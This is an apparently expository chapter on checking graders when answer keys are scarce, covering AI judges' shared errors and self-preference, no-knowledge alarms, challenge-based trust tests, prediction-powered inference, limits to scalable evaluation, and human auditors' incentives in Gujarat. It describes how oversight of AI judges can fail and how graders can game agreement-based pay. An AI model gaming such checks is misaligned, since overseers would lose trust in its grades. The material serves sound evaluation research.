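Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if they erred independently. Take two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions. They would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option another 1.3%, so expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is about 0.31. Independent models score 0 and identical ones 1. (The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

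Both teams found that more accurate models share more errors, even when they come from different developers. Goel and colleagues saw this across 130 models. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this pattern, since good models that all give the right answer to a wrongly keyed question will appear to share an error. Still, a principal who replaces weak judges with strong ones may get judges that are better but less independent.

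Shared errors also distort the grades. A judge that grades other models by comparing their answers with its own will count a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that such judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company, and underrate more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, and this link weakened but remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They note that this is a correlation, and that establishing the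 cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

These models are now old, but newer studies find the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions and the best single model on 90%, even though at least one model was right on 98%. A principal with no answer key wouldn't know which model was best, so he might reasonably still use the majority vote, but he shouldn't expect it to be as accurate as a vote of 15 independent opinions.

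If nine judges were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority of them would be right 98% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how far real panels fall short, using a measure from survey statistics. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine judges come down to two when ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation a hundred judges would be worth only 2.3. The same discount applies when a safety assessment counts several related tests as separate evidence.

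Earlier work found that panels of small models beat a single judge, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* points out that this work compared the panel with its average member, which is easy to beat. The paper also found that the established ways of combining votes couldn't close the gap that correlation between judges creates. A method called CARE, which tries to model the correlations, reduced errors by up to 25%. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), it matters which judges overlap as well as how much, because judges may share training data, a model family or later training.

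### An alarm that needs no right answers

If two graders disagree on 30% of items, each of those items has at least one wrong grade, so one of the graders must be wrong on at least 15% of all items. This is true however their errors are related.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to graders with more than two possible verdicts. The principal sets a standard, for example that a grader must be right on at least 70% of the items of each type. The method then checks, for every possible make-up of the answer key, whether both graders could meet the standard. If they could not both meet it under any of them, at least one grader must fall short.

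His example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a test in which graders say whether chatbot answer A is better, answer B is better, or the two are tied. One grader is GPT-4 and the other is a panel of the researchers who built the test. The method looks only at how often each gave each verdict:

| Verdict | GPT-4 | Researchers | Most such items the key could contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 5 | 4 | 5 |
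| B is better | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| Tie | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 23 |

The researchers called only three ties, so if the answer key contained five, they could score at most 3 out of 5 on ties, or 60%, which is below the 70% standard. The key can therefore contain at most four ties. By the same argument, it can contain at most five items where A is better and 14 where B is better. Those limits add up to 23, but there are 25 items, so no answer key exists on which both graders meet the standard.

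Corrada-Emmanuel sets the standard at 50% and mistakenly concludes that the alarm goes off there too. If the researchers' verdicts were all correct, the researchers would have a perfect score and GPT-4 would get 3 out of 4, 10 out of 18 and 3 out of 3, all above half. Because this answer key clears both graders, the alarm should stay off. It does go off at any standard above two thirds.

Judged against the majority vote of outside experts, GPT-4 was right on 25% of the items where A was better, and the researchers were right on 14% of the ties, so both fell below 70% on at least one type of item. The alarm couldn't have shown that both fell short, because it proves only that at least one grader does, without identifying which. The test may also be at fault, if some of its questions have no right answer.

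When the alarm stays off, the principal learns very little. Graders who agree on everything will never set it off, even if they are wrong about everything, because some possible answer key always matches their verdicts. The alarm is an easy way to catch bad graders whose errors differ, but it misses errors they share.

### Testing a grader with challenges

De Wynter's *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (2025) presents the No-Data Algorithm, which is meant to establish that a single grader can be trusted, without any right answers. It uses an idea from cryptography, where someone can prove that they know a secret by passing random challenges that a bluffer would eventually fail.

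The algorithm needs a rubric of yes/no criteria and a rule that combines the results into a grade. In one experiment, the items were strings of ones and zeros, and a string's label was 1 if it met at least two of three criteria. The criteria included whether the string had an even number of ones and whether it had more than five. The grader claims to know the right labels. A verifier has the criteria but not the rule for combining them.

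For each item, the grader produces a new item that should receive the same label. The verifier picks one of two challenges at random. One checks whether parts of the new item match parts of the original on every criterion, including each clause of any compound criterion. The other checks whether the two items as a whole get the same results on the criteria. The test of that item ends if the grader fails and continues with another round if it passes.

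De Wynter argues that a grader who doesn't know the labels can prepare for one of the verifier's two challenges but not both. The verifier picks each challenge half the time, so this grader gets through a round with probability 1/2, not the 1/4 that De Wynter gives. The chance of getting through r rounds is therefore (1/2)^r. After three rounds it is 12.5%, rather than the 1.6% that De Wynter's figure implies, and it takes six rounds to bring it down to 1.6%.

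More rounds would fix that, but neither challenge tests the rule for combining the criteria. A grader that thinks a string must meet all three criteria to be labelled 1, when two are enough, can produce matching strings and pass both challenges every time, yet still mislabel every string that meets exactly two. In De Wynter's own results, a simple program called a decision tree passed every check while labelling only 62% of the strings correctly, on a set where guessing would get 50%. This shows that passing both challenges is not equivalent to knowing the right labels, though his proof treats it as if it were.

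The verifier must also be able to apply the rubric. That is easy for strings of digits, but de Wynter's more realistic test used chatbot replies in West Frisian, a language with few labelled examples. In that test, the grader and the verifier were both GPT-4.1 with different prompts, so they could have misread things in the same way. He had also tuned the prompts on labelled examples, which a principal without right answers wouldn't have.

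GPT-4.1 passed the challenges on about 87% of items when it worked from the proper rubric, and on about 1% when it didn't. A weaker model that knew little Frisian passed about 35% even with the proper rubric. A low pass rate is therefore a good reason to distrust a grader, but a high one shows only that the grader can work with the rubric. That falls short of the "cryptographically secure" trust that *The No-Data Algorithm*, de Wynter's online summary, promises. Like an automated test, the method also needs someone to write down the criteria, which isn't possible for much expert work.

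### Giving some judges more weight

If some judges are better than others, it seems wasteful to give them equal votes. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a weight for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that also underlies reward models:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = σ(γₖ(s(A) − s(B)))

Here s is the quality of a model and γₖ measures how sharply judge k responds to differences in quality. If A leads by 2 points, as in the earlier example, a judge with γ = 1 prefers it 88% of the time, one with γ = 3 nearly always, and one with γ = 0.1 only 55% of the time. The method estimates the scores s and the weights γ together from the judges' choices.

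In simulations where judges differed in quality, giving them equal weight produced margins of error that shrank around a wrong answer as the data grew. Weighting the judges differently avoided this, though the simulated judges all made independent errors. On real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots, the weighted ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with the human ranking, compared with 0.970 for the unweighted one. Weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first.

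Xu and colleagues point out that γ measures how well a judge's choices fit the ranking the method has learned, so a judge with a high weight can still be wrong. If six judges prefer longer answers and two prefer correct ones, the method may learn to rank by length and treat the two good judges as unreliable. The method works best when bad judges are erratic, because their errors then cancel out. Xu and colleagues assume that judges' errors are independent and leave shared biases to later work.

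### Paying graders for agreement

Graders who know that nobody can check their work may do it carelessly. *Peer prediction* schemes are meant to prevent this by basing each grader's pay on how their report compares with another grader's. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the original version in 2005.

The simplest scheme pays each of two graders a dollar whenever they agree. If both read carefully and each is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, they agree on 68% of items and earn an average of 68 cents per item. If both pass everything without reading it, they always agree and earn the full dollar. Passing everything is an *uninformative equilibrium*, meaning that neither grader can gain by changing strategy alone and their reports contain no information about the work.

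In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh showed how to remove the reward for that strategy. Their scheme takes the rate at which two graders' reports match on the same item and subtracts the rate at which they match on different items. Two graders who pass everything match equally often in both cases, so they earn nothing. If half the work is good, the careful graders match on different items 50% of the time and earn 18 cents.

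Yet two graders who pass every answer longer than average will agree on every item, while their verdicts on different items will match only half the time. They earn 50 cents, nearly three times as much as the careful readers, without judging quality. Developers who train AI judges to agree with one another could create the same incentive. A principal could catch such graders with a few cases he has already checked, such as a long answer he knows is wrong.

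## How far a small number of checked cases goes

Checking answers takes a lot of time or money, so a principal may be able to check only fifty or a few hundred in a batch of ten thousand. He can use these checks to correct the grader's estimates for the whole batch, such as the share of good answers, and to decide whether to keep the grader.

### Correcting a pass rate

The grader from the earlier examples passes 90% of good work and 20% of bad work. It would pass 20% of a batch that was all bad and 90% of one that was all good. An observed pass rate of 62% lies 42 points along that 70-point range, so 60% of the work is good:

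true share good = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate) = (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.60

The true-pass rate is the share of good work that the grader passes. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges.

Suppose the principal checks 100 random answers to estimate the grader's error rates. He finds 60 good ones, of which the grader passed 54, and 40 bad ones, of which it passed 8. The corrected estimate of the share of good answers is 60%, give or take about 10 points by Lee and colleagues' uncertainty formula, even if the grader has marked a million other answers. Halving that margin takes about four times as many checked cases.

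The correction becomes unstable when a grader passes good and bad work at similar rates. If it passes 90% of good work and 80% of bad work, a one-point error in the observed pass rate shifts the corrected figure by ten points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, therefore advises researchers to report the gap between the two rates before they rely on a corrected figure.

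The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the checked cases as on the rest. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used an automated judge to decide whether points made by different reviewers were similar. The researchers checked 164 pairs of points, and the judge had correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 different ones. They then applied those rates to 65,704 pairs and listed the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation.

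The assumption is riskiest when a principal compares two models. Suppose the grader passes 90% of good answers from either model, but model B writes more persuasive wrong answers, so the grader passes 40% of B's bad answers and only 20% of A's. If 60% of A's answers and 50% of B's are good, the grader passes 62% of A's answers and 65% of B's. A principal who corrects both figures with A's error rates will estimate that 60% of A's answers and 64% of B's are good, and will wrongly rank B higher.

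Fiedler found this kind of reversal with real models on biology questions, where a corrected comparison put the worse model ahead with high confidence. For one judge in that test, the gap between the two rates was 38 points on one model's answers and 9 on the other's.

### Combining many AI grades with a few checked ones

The principal who checked 100 answers gained nothing from the grader. If he had ignored it and counted the good answers in his random sample, 60 of 100, he would also have estimated 60%, give or take about 10 points. The correction uses the checked cases only to estimate the grader's error rates, not the share of answers that are good.

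*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, uses both kinds of evidence. The AI grades the whole batch, the principal checks a random sample from it, and he subtracts the average error he finds in the sample:

estimate = AI's pass rate in the batch − (AI's pass rate in the sample − true share good in the sample)

Suppose an AI grader passes 64% of a batch of answers. In a random sample of 100, it passes 62, but checking shows that only 60 are good. The AI's pass rate in the sample is 2 percentage points too high, so we subtract 2 from 64 and estimate that 62% of the batch is good. This method works whatever mistakes the AI makes, provided the sample is random and not too small. It gains precision over using the checked sample alone because a sample that happens to contain too many good answers usually has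 a higher AI pass rate too, so the subtraction cancels much of the sampling error.

A poor grader can add more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by weighting the AI's grades by how informative they are, with a weight of zero if they are useless. With the best weight, and many more AI grades than checked cases, the share of checks saved equals the squared correlation between the AI's grades and the true ones. That is about 0.5 for the grader in the example, so the 100 checked cases give as precise an estimate as 200 would without the AI's grades, and the margin of error falls from 10 points to 7.

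Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on machine translation, using six datasets in which people had scored every translation. They hid most of the human scores and estimated the quality difference between pairs of systems. Intervals based on one AI judge alone were narrow, but they contained the true difference only about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Adding a small sample of human scores brought the figure close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from that sample alone.

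The saving is worthwhile only if the judge is fairly good. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* suggests, based on simulations, using a judge when the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and dropping the judge when it is below 0.2. The paper's accompanying software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 checked cases.

Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction when the checked cases come from somewhere else, such as last year's work, which may have contained a different share of good answers. The older correction can still be right then, while prediction-powered inference can be biased. But it is right only if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether the work is good, and Fiedler's biology results show how badly that assumption can fail. A fresh random sample is safer if the principal can get one.

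The results of a small check can depend heavily on which cases are checked. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examined an AI judge in a system that turns ordinary questions into database queries. On 200 random questions, the judge agreed moderately well with people (0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On 234 cases that it had flagged, agreement was no better than chance (0.04). Part of the difference probably comes from how the cases were selected, because a judge's verdicts vary little among cases it has already flagged. A principal who checked only the flagged cases would have thought the judge worthless, while checking only random cases might not have revealed how bad its flags were.

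### Why a judge can at most halve the checking

Developers most want to check fewer cases when a new model may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of checked cases needed to measure the model's score. This limit applies to every method of correcting the judge's scores that is right on average no matter what errors the judge makes.

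Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge grades 900 of the 1,000 correctly. The judge then makes as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find, 100 of each. How much the judge helps depends on which answers it misgrades.

| The judge's 100 mistakes | Answers it fails | Wrong answers among them | Checks needed instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All false fails | 200 | 100 | 56 |
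| Half false fails, half false passes | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| All false passes | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the top row, every answer the judge passes is right, so only the 200 it fails are still uncertain, and each of those is as likely to be right as wrong. Statisticians measure uncertainty about a yes/no question by multiplying the two probabilities. Before the judge's verdict, that gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per answer. Afterwards, a fifth of the answers have an uncertainty of 0.5 × 0.5 and the rest have none, which averages 0.05. The principal therefore still needs 56% of the checks he would need without the judge. In the bottom row, the judge passes everything, which gives him no information, although it still agrees with the true grades 90% of the time.

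Making both the model and the judge more accurate doesn't help much. If both are right 99% of the time, the judge makes fewer mistakes, but there are also fewer wrong answers to find, and at best you still need just over half the checks. To reduce the checks further, the judge has to make fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes half as many, the limit falls to a quarter of the checks, and if it makes a tenth as many, to a twentieth.

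In their proof, Dorner and colleagues first showed that no such correction can beat prediction-powered inference with the best weight, which reduces the number of true grades needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones. They then showed that this squared correlation can't exceed one half when the judge agrees with the true grades at least half the time but no more often than the model is right.

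In the experiments, the savings were often smaller than the theorem allows. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B graded other models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, by comparing answers with their own. The possible saving stayed below half except when the strongest judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It also stayed below half on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for experts choosing between chatbot answers. Letting a judge give a probability instead of a plain verdict helped somewhat, but the saving still didn't exceed the limit when the model was better than the judge. These models are old, but the proof covers any judge, including a crowd of poorly instructed people.

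Judges that compare answers with their own tend to underrate more accurate models, and Dorner and colleagues show that this can reverse a whole ranking. This happens if several models answer yes/no questions and each model gets right everything the judge gets right, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as wrong, so the best model ranks last.

The limit doesn't apply where grading is much easier than doing the work, because the judge may then make far fewer mistakes than the model. It also applies only to measuring an average score. A judge that marks 200 answers as wrong, including all 100 that really are wrong, would still be very useful for finding and fixing those errors.

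### A rule for removing a grader

A principal could decide whether to keep a grader by checking a fixed number of cases and counting the errors. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method that usually needs fewer checks, because the inspector can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

The principal first chooses an error rate he can accept, say 5%, and one he can't, say 15%. He also chooses how often he is willing to make each wrong decision, say 5% of the time. After each check he compares how well the two error rates explain the record so far. An error is three times as likely from a grader with the higher rate (0.15 / 0.05), so each error multiplies the odds against the grader by 3. Each clean check multiplies them by 0.85 / 0.95, or about 0.895. Starting from 1, he removes the grader if the figure reaches 19 and keeps it if the figure falls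 to 1/19. (The 19 is 0.95 / 0.05, from the 5% risks.)

Each error multiplies the figure by 3, and each clean check multiplies it by about 0.895. Three errors and three clean checks give 27 × 0.895³, or about 19.3, so three errors within the first six checks mean removal. If there are no errors, the figure falls below 1/19 at the 27th check.

| Errors so far | Remove if they occur within the first | Keep after this many checks in total |
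|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 27 |
| 1 | – | 38 |
| 2 | – | 49 |
| 3 | 6 | 60 |
| 4 | 17 | 70 |

A grader with a true error rate of 5% would need roughly 50 checks on average, and one with a rate of 15% would need roughly 40. A test with a fixed number of checks would need about 90 for the same protection against a wrong result. If the true rate is between 5% and 15%, the sequential test tends to take longer and could either pass or fail the grader.

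The principal has to set both rates before he starts, choose the cases at random and keep the grader from knowing which ones he will check. He also has to decide what counts as an error. If false passes hurt him, he can check only work that the grader passed and count each bad item as an error. The error rate he measures then depends partly on how much bad work comes in, so he may remove a grader that hasn't changed.

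If a grader's true error rate is p, the chance that n checks in a row find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n clean checks, you can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. After 27 clean checks that bound is about 11%, so keeping a grader at that point doesn't mean that its error rate is 5%. A bound of 1% takes about 300 clean checks and a bound of one in a thousand takes about 3,000, so a short record can't justify relying on a grader where even rare mistakes are disastrous.

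### Planting known failures

When serious failures are rare, a random sample may contain none. A principal can write examples of such failures and see whether the grader catches them. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students, tested 21 AI judges this way (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, 2026). The judges look for problems such as unsafe advice to students, false claims and excessive praise.

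False alarms overwhelmed the staff who reviewed the judges' flags. Over six months, the judges produced about 140,000 flags in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second AI judge disagreed with 94% of them. In one incident, a vendor's upgrade to the model behind the factual-accuracy judge cut the pass rate from 97% to 11% in a day, although the work being graded hadn't become worse. A principal should therefore treat an upgraded judge as a new grader and start a new record for it.

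The team now required a judge to fail a response on every run, up to five, before flagging it, though some judges still ran only once. The team also chose the best underlying model for each judge and rewrote many of the instructions so that judges flagged only clear, serious failures. Before the rewrite, the judge for excessive praise had flagged any response with three praising phrases close together, even if the response also corrected the student's mistakes.

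Making judges more lenient could have made them miss real failures. To guard against this, the team used 570 invented responses, each with an obvious, severe failure that a person had confirmed. The judges for the most serious problems had to catch every failure they were responsible for detecting. The team measured false alarms on a separate set of 2,482 invented test cases.

| | Before | After |
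|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 test cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were right | 0.6% | 49% |
| Planted failures caught by the worst judge | 73% | 100% |

The three changes improved the flags, and the planted failures showed that the judges hadn't become too lenient to catch severe problems. Rohlfs and colleagues can't tell how much each change contributed. They also chose the settings using the same test cases they report results on, so the judges may do worse on new cases.

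The 100% catch rate is limited evidence that the judges are reliable. One judge was tested on only 12 planted failures, and a judge that misses about a quarter of such failures could still catch all 12. Even that limit assumes fresh cases, but the team had adjusted the judges until they caught these ones. The planted failures were also deliberately obvious, so the result doesn't show whether the judges would catch subtle ones.

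Repeated runs did not remove every false alarm. The judge that checks for incomplete responses raised 20 flags, each confirmed by five runs of the same model, and all 20 were wrong.

### When the checkable cases are the easy ones

All these methods assume that the checked cases resemble the rest. But people most want help with work that nobody can easily check, and the cases they can check may also be easier for the grader.

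*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges of answers to 200 questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 of the questions, with reference answers, and the researchers took the other 40, on mathematics and reasoning, from an existing test. Six language models answered every question, and people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Five of those models then acted as judges, and the researchers separated the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

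The table shows how closely GPT-4o agreed with the human markers when it had to pick which of two answers was correct, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Reference answer given to the judge | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without an expert's answer to compare against, GPT-4o was a good judge only on questions it could answer itself. With one, its agreement on the other questions rose to 0.83, so it had graded them badly mostly because it didn't know the right answer, not because they were harder to grade. The other four judges showed the same pattern, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, could grade better with expert answers than GPT-4o did without them. But expert answers that were slightly wrong could be worse than none.

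Newer models can answer more questions, but the same problem may return on harder ones. Suppose a judge grades 95% of answers correctly when it can solve the question itself and 60% when it can't. If it can solve 90% of the checked cases, the principal will measure its accuracy at about 92%. If it can solve only 30% of the cases that nobody can check, its accuracy there will be about 71%, which the principal can't measure.

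An AI judge's agreement with human graders can depend on who wrote the work as well as on how difficult it is. In *BenGER*, the AI judge's scores for whether the legal result was correct had a correlation of 0.76 with human scores on human-written solutions, but only 0.62 on AI-written ones.

A random sample protects the principal only if he can establish the right grade for every item in it. Krumdick and colleagues left out the 14% of answers on which their markers reached no consensus or agreed that they weren't sure. A judge that is right on 95% of the other 86% could be right on anywhere from 82% to 96% of all the answers. This range widens as the share of work that can't be checked grows, and checking more of the easy cases doesn't narrow it.

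## Experiments on human graders and their incentives

Methods that estimate a grader's error rate from checked cases treat that rate as fixed, but for a human grader it can change depending on who hires him and what happens if he is wrong. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

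### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A 1996 court order made Gujarat's most polluting factories submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited the factory in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gas, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. The court wanted the audits to help the regulator enforce pollution limits, but the factory chose and paid the auditor. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and did little more than formally review them.

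Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports, but hardly anyone checked their readings. Plants said they paid about $480 for an audit on average, while proper sampling and laboratory work cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial. An outsider could have guessed from the prices alone that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

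The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. The researchers left 240 under the old rules and randomly chose 233 for new ones:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat $900 per plant, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. A second, independent assessment of a random sample of a grader's work is called a *back-check*.
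- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, and those plants' auditors had no warning. The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limit.

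| | According to back-checks | According to auditors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| New rules | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

Under the old rules, 44% of readings should have shown a violation. Auditors reported at least 29 of those 44 percentage points as compliant, so they passed about two thirds or more of the violations. The new rules cut the gap between actual and reported violations by 81%.

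Extra filtering on audit day probably explains little of the gap, because plants knew the date under both sets of rules and the gap nearly disappeared under the new ones. The new rules also changed how individual firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest auditors. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new ones. These auditors could measure pollution accurately, and they did so more often when they had a financial reason to.

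About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. Average levels were 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The size of this effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

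Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This is probably because accurate reports gave only the dirtiest plants a strong reason to clean up. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

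The trial can't separate the effects of the four changes, because the researchers introduced them together. Two findings hint at the separate effects. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old rules. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a back-check there. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change would have been weak alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work.

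### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for fine particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, 73% of auditors' particle readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit, and 7% exceeded it. In the back-checks, 19% fell in that range and 59% exceeded the limit.

A principal can plot the auditors' readings and see this cluster without knowing how to sample chimney gas. An auditor who invents a reading wants the plant to pass without attracting attention, so a number slightly below the limit is a natural choice. Real readings were more spread out. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors reported, perhaps because writing down a routine pass took less work than measuring and documenting an unusually low reading.

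The cluster alone doesn't prove fraud. Plants might spend just enough on equipment to get under the limit, or the regulator might have set a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. In either case the true readings would cluster too, and only the back-checks showed that they didn't. A principal can still use the cluster to decide which graders to back-check first.

This clustering appears only when graders report a number and know the threshold, so a principal who receives only "pass" or "fail" should ask for the underlying measurements. An auditor who expects the principal to look for clusters can also spread out his invented numbers. The reform reduced false reporting but did not end it. Under the new rules, 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

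### Testing remedies one at a time

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) used a laboratory experiment, which let them test remedies separately. Their 936 participants traded in markets for a credence good, one whose buyers can't tell what quality they need. A seller posted prices for a cheap treatment and an expensive one, and the buyer decided whether to deal with her. The seller then learned which treatment the buyer needed, provided one of the two and charged one of the two prices. The researchers switched four rules on and off in every combination, which gave 16 versions of the market.

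| Rule | What it meant | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The seller had to provide a treatment that solved the problem | Much better outcomes |
| Verifiability | The seller had to charge for the treatment she provided | A minor improvement at best |
| Reputation | Buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before | Little change |
| Competition | Buyers could compare prices and choose a seller | Lower prices and more trade, but no greater efficiency without liability |

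Theory had predicted that either liability or verifiability would be enough. Verifiability may have done worse because it works only if sellers set prices that earn them the same profit whichever service they provide, and buyers understand why those prices are safer. Liability doesn't depend on either condition because it stops sellers from providing too little.

In the laboratory, the rules made it impossible for sellers to escape liability. Outside it, someone has to discover bad work before the seller can be held liable. Gujarat's auditors were checked so little that the threat of losing their certificates did not keep them honest.

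Reputation is also likely to work less well for grading than it did in the laboratory. Letting buyers recognise sellers made little difference there, even though buyers found out whether each treatment had solved their problem. People who buy grades often don't get even that information.

Dulleck and colleagues also cite evidence from medicine on experts who sell the remedy they recommend. Japanese doctors often dispense the drugs they prescribe, and a 2007 study by Toshiaki Iizuka found that their prescriptions responded to the profit on each drug, after controlling for patients' health. However, another 2007 study, of coronary artery disease, found that combining diagnosis and treatment could improve patients' health under some conditions, though it raised costs.

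### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Some charge the companies that issue the debt, and others charge the investors who use the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared the ratings one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

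Because both agencies rated the same companies, a difference in their clients can't explain the gap. But nobody assigned companies at random, and those that bring an agency more business may be harder to rate for other reasons. The study is therefore evidence that payment affects ratings, but weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial.

Another 2011 study, by Griffin and Tang, compared two teams within a single rating agency. It found that the internal surveillance team judged collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by pools of debt) more accurately than the business-oriented team that produced the ratings, and that the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Like the Gujarat firms that worked under both sets of rules, this agency had the skill to do better than its published ratings suggested.

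In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. This makes it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee when it dislikes the rating, but the issuer can still choose a different agency next time. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

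### When graders have no stake in the result

Graders can be unreliable even when nobody pays them for a favourable verdict. Reviewers for the NeurIPS conference are unpaid volunteers. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees and compared the decisions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

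| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 26% | 23% |
| Rate expected from random decisions | 38% | 35% |

(The 580 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews.)

The 23% disagreement rate understates how much acceptance depended on the choice of committee, because most submissions are rejected and two committees can easily agree on those. In 2021 the two committees made 401 acceptances in total, and in 203 of them the other committee had rejected the paper. About half of the accepted papers would therefore have been different if the organisers had rerun the process with new reviewers. The 2014 result was almost the same.

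An acceptance was still some evidence of quality. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee rejected. The committees agreed much less on which papers to select for special presentation. They picked 29 and 25 papers, with only three in common, though they also considered how widely a paper would appeal.

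Afterwards, the organisers asked the senior reviewers about the papers on which their committees had disagreed, and received responses about 99 of the 203. In 48% of responses, the reviewer said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in 7% the reviewer thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed, so differences in taste can't explain every disagreement.

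Some authors put more effort into answering the reviews of the higher-scoring copy, which may have affected the experiment's results somewhat.

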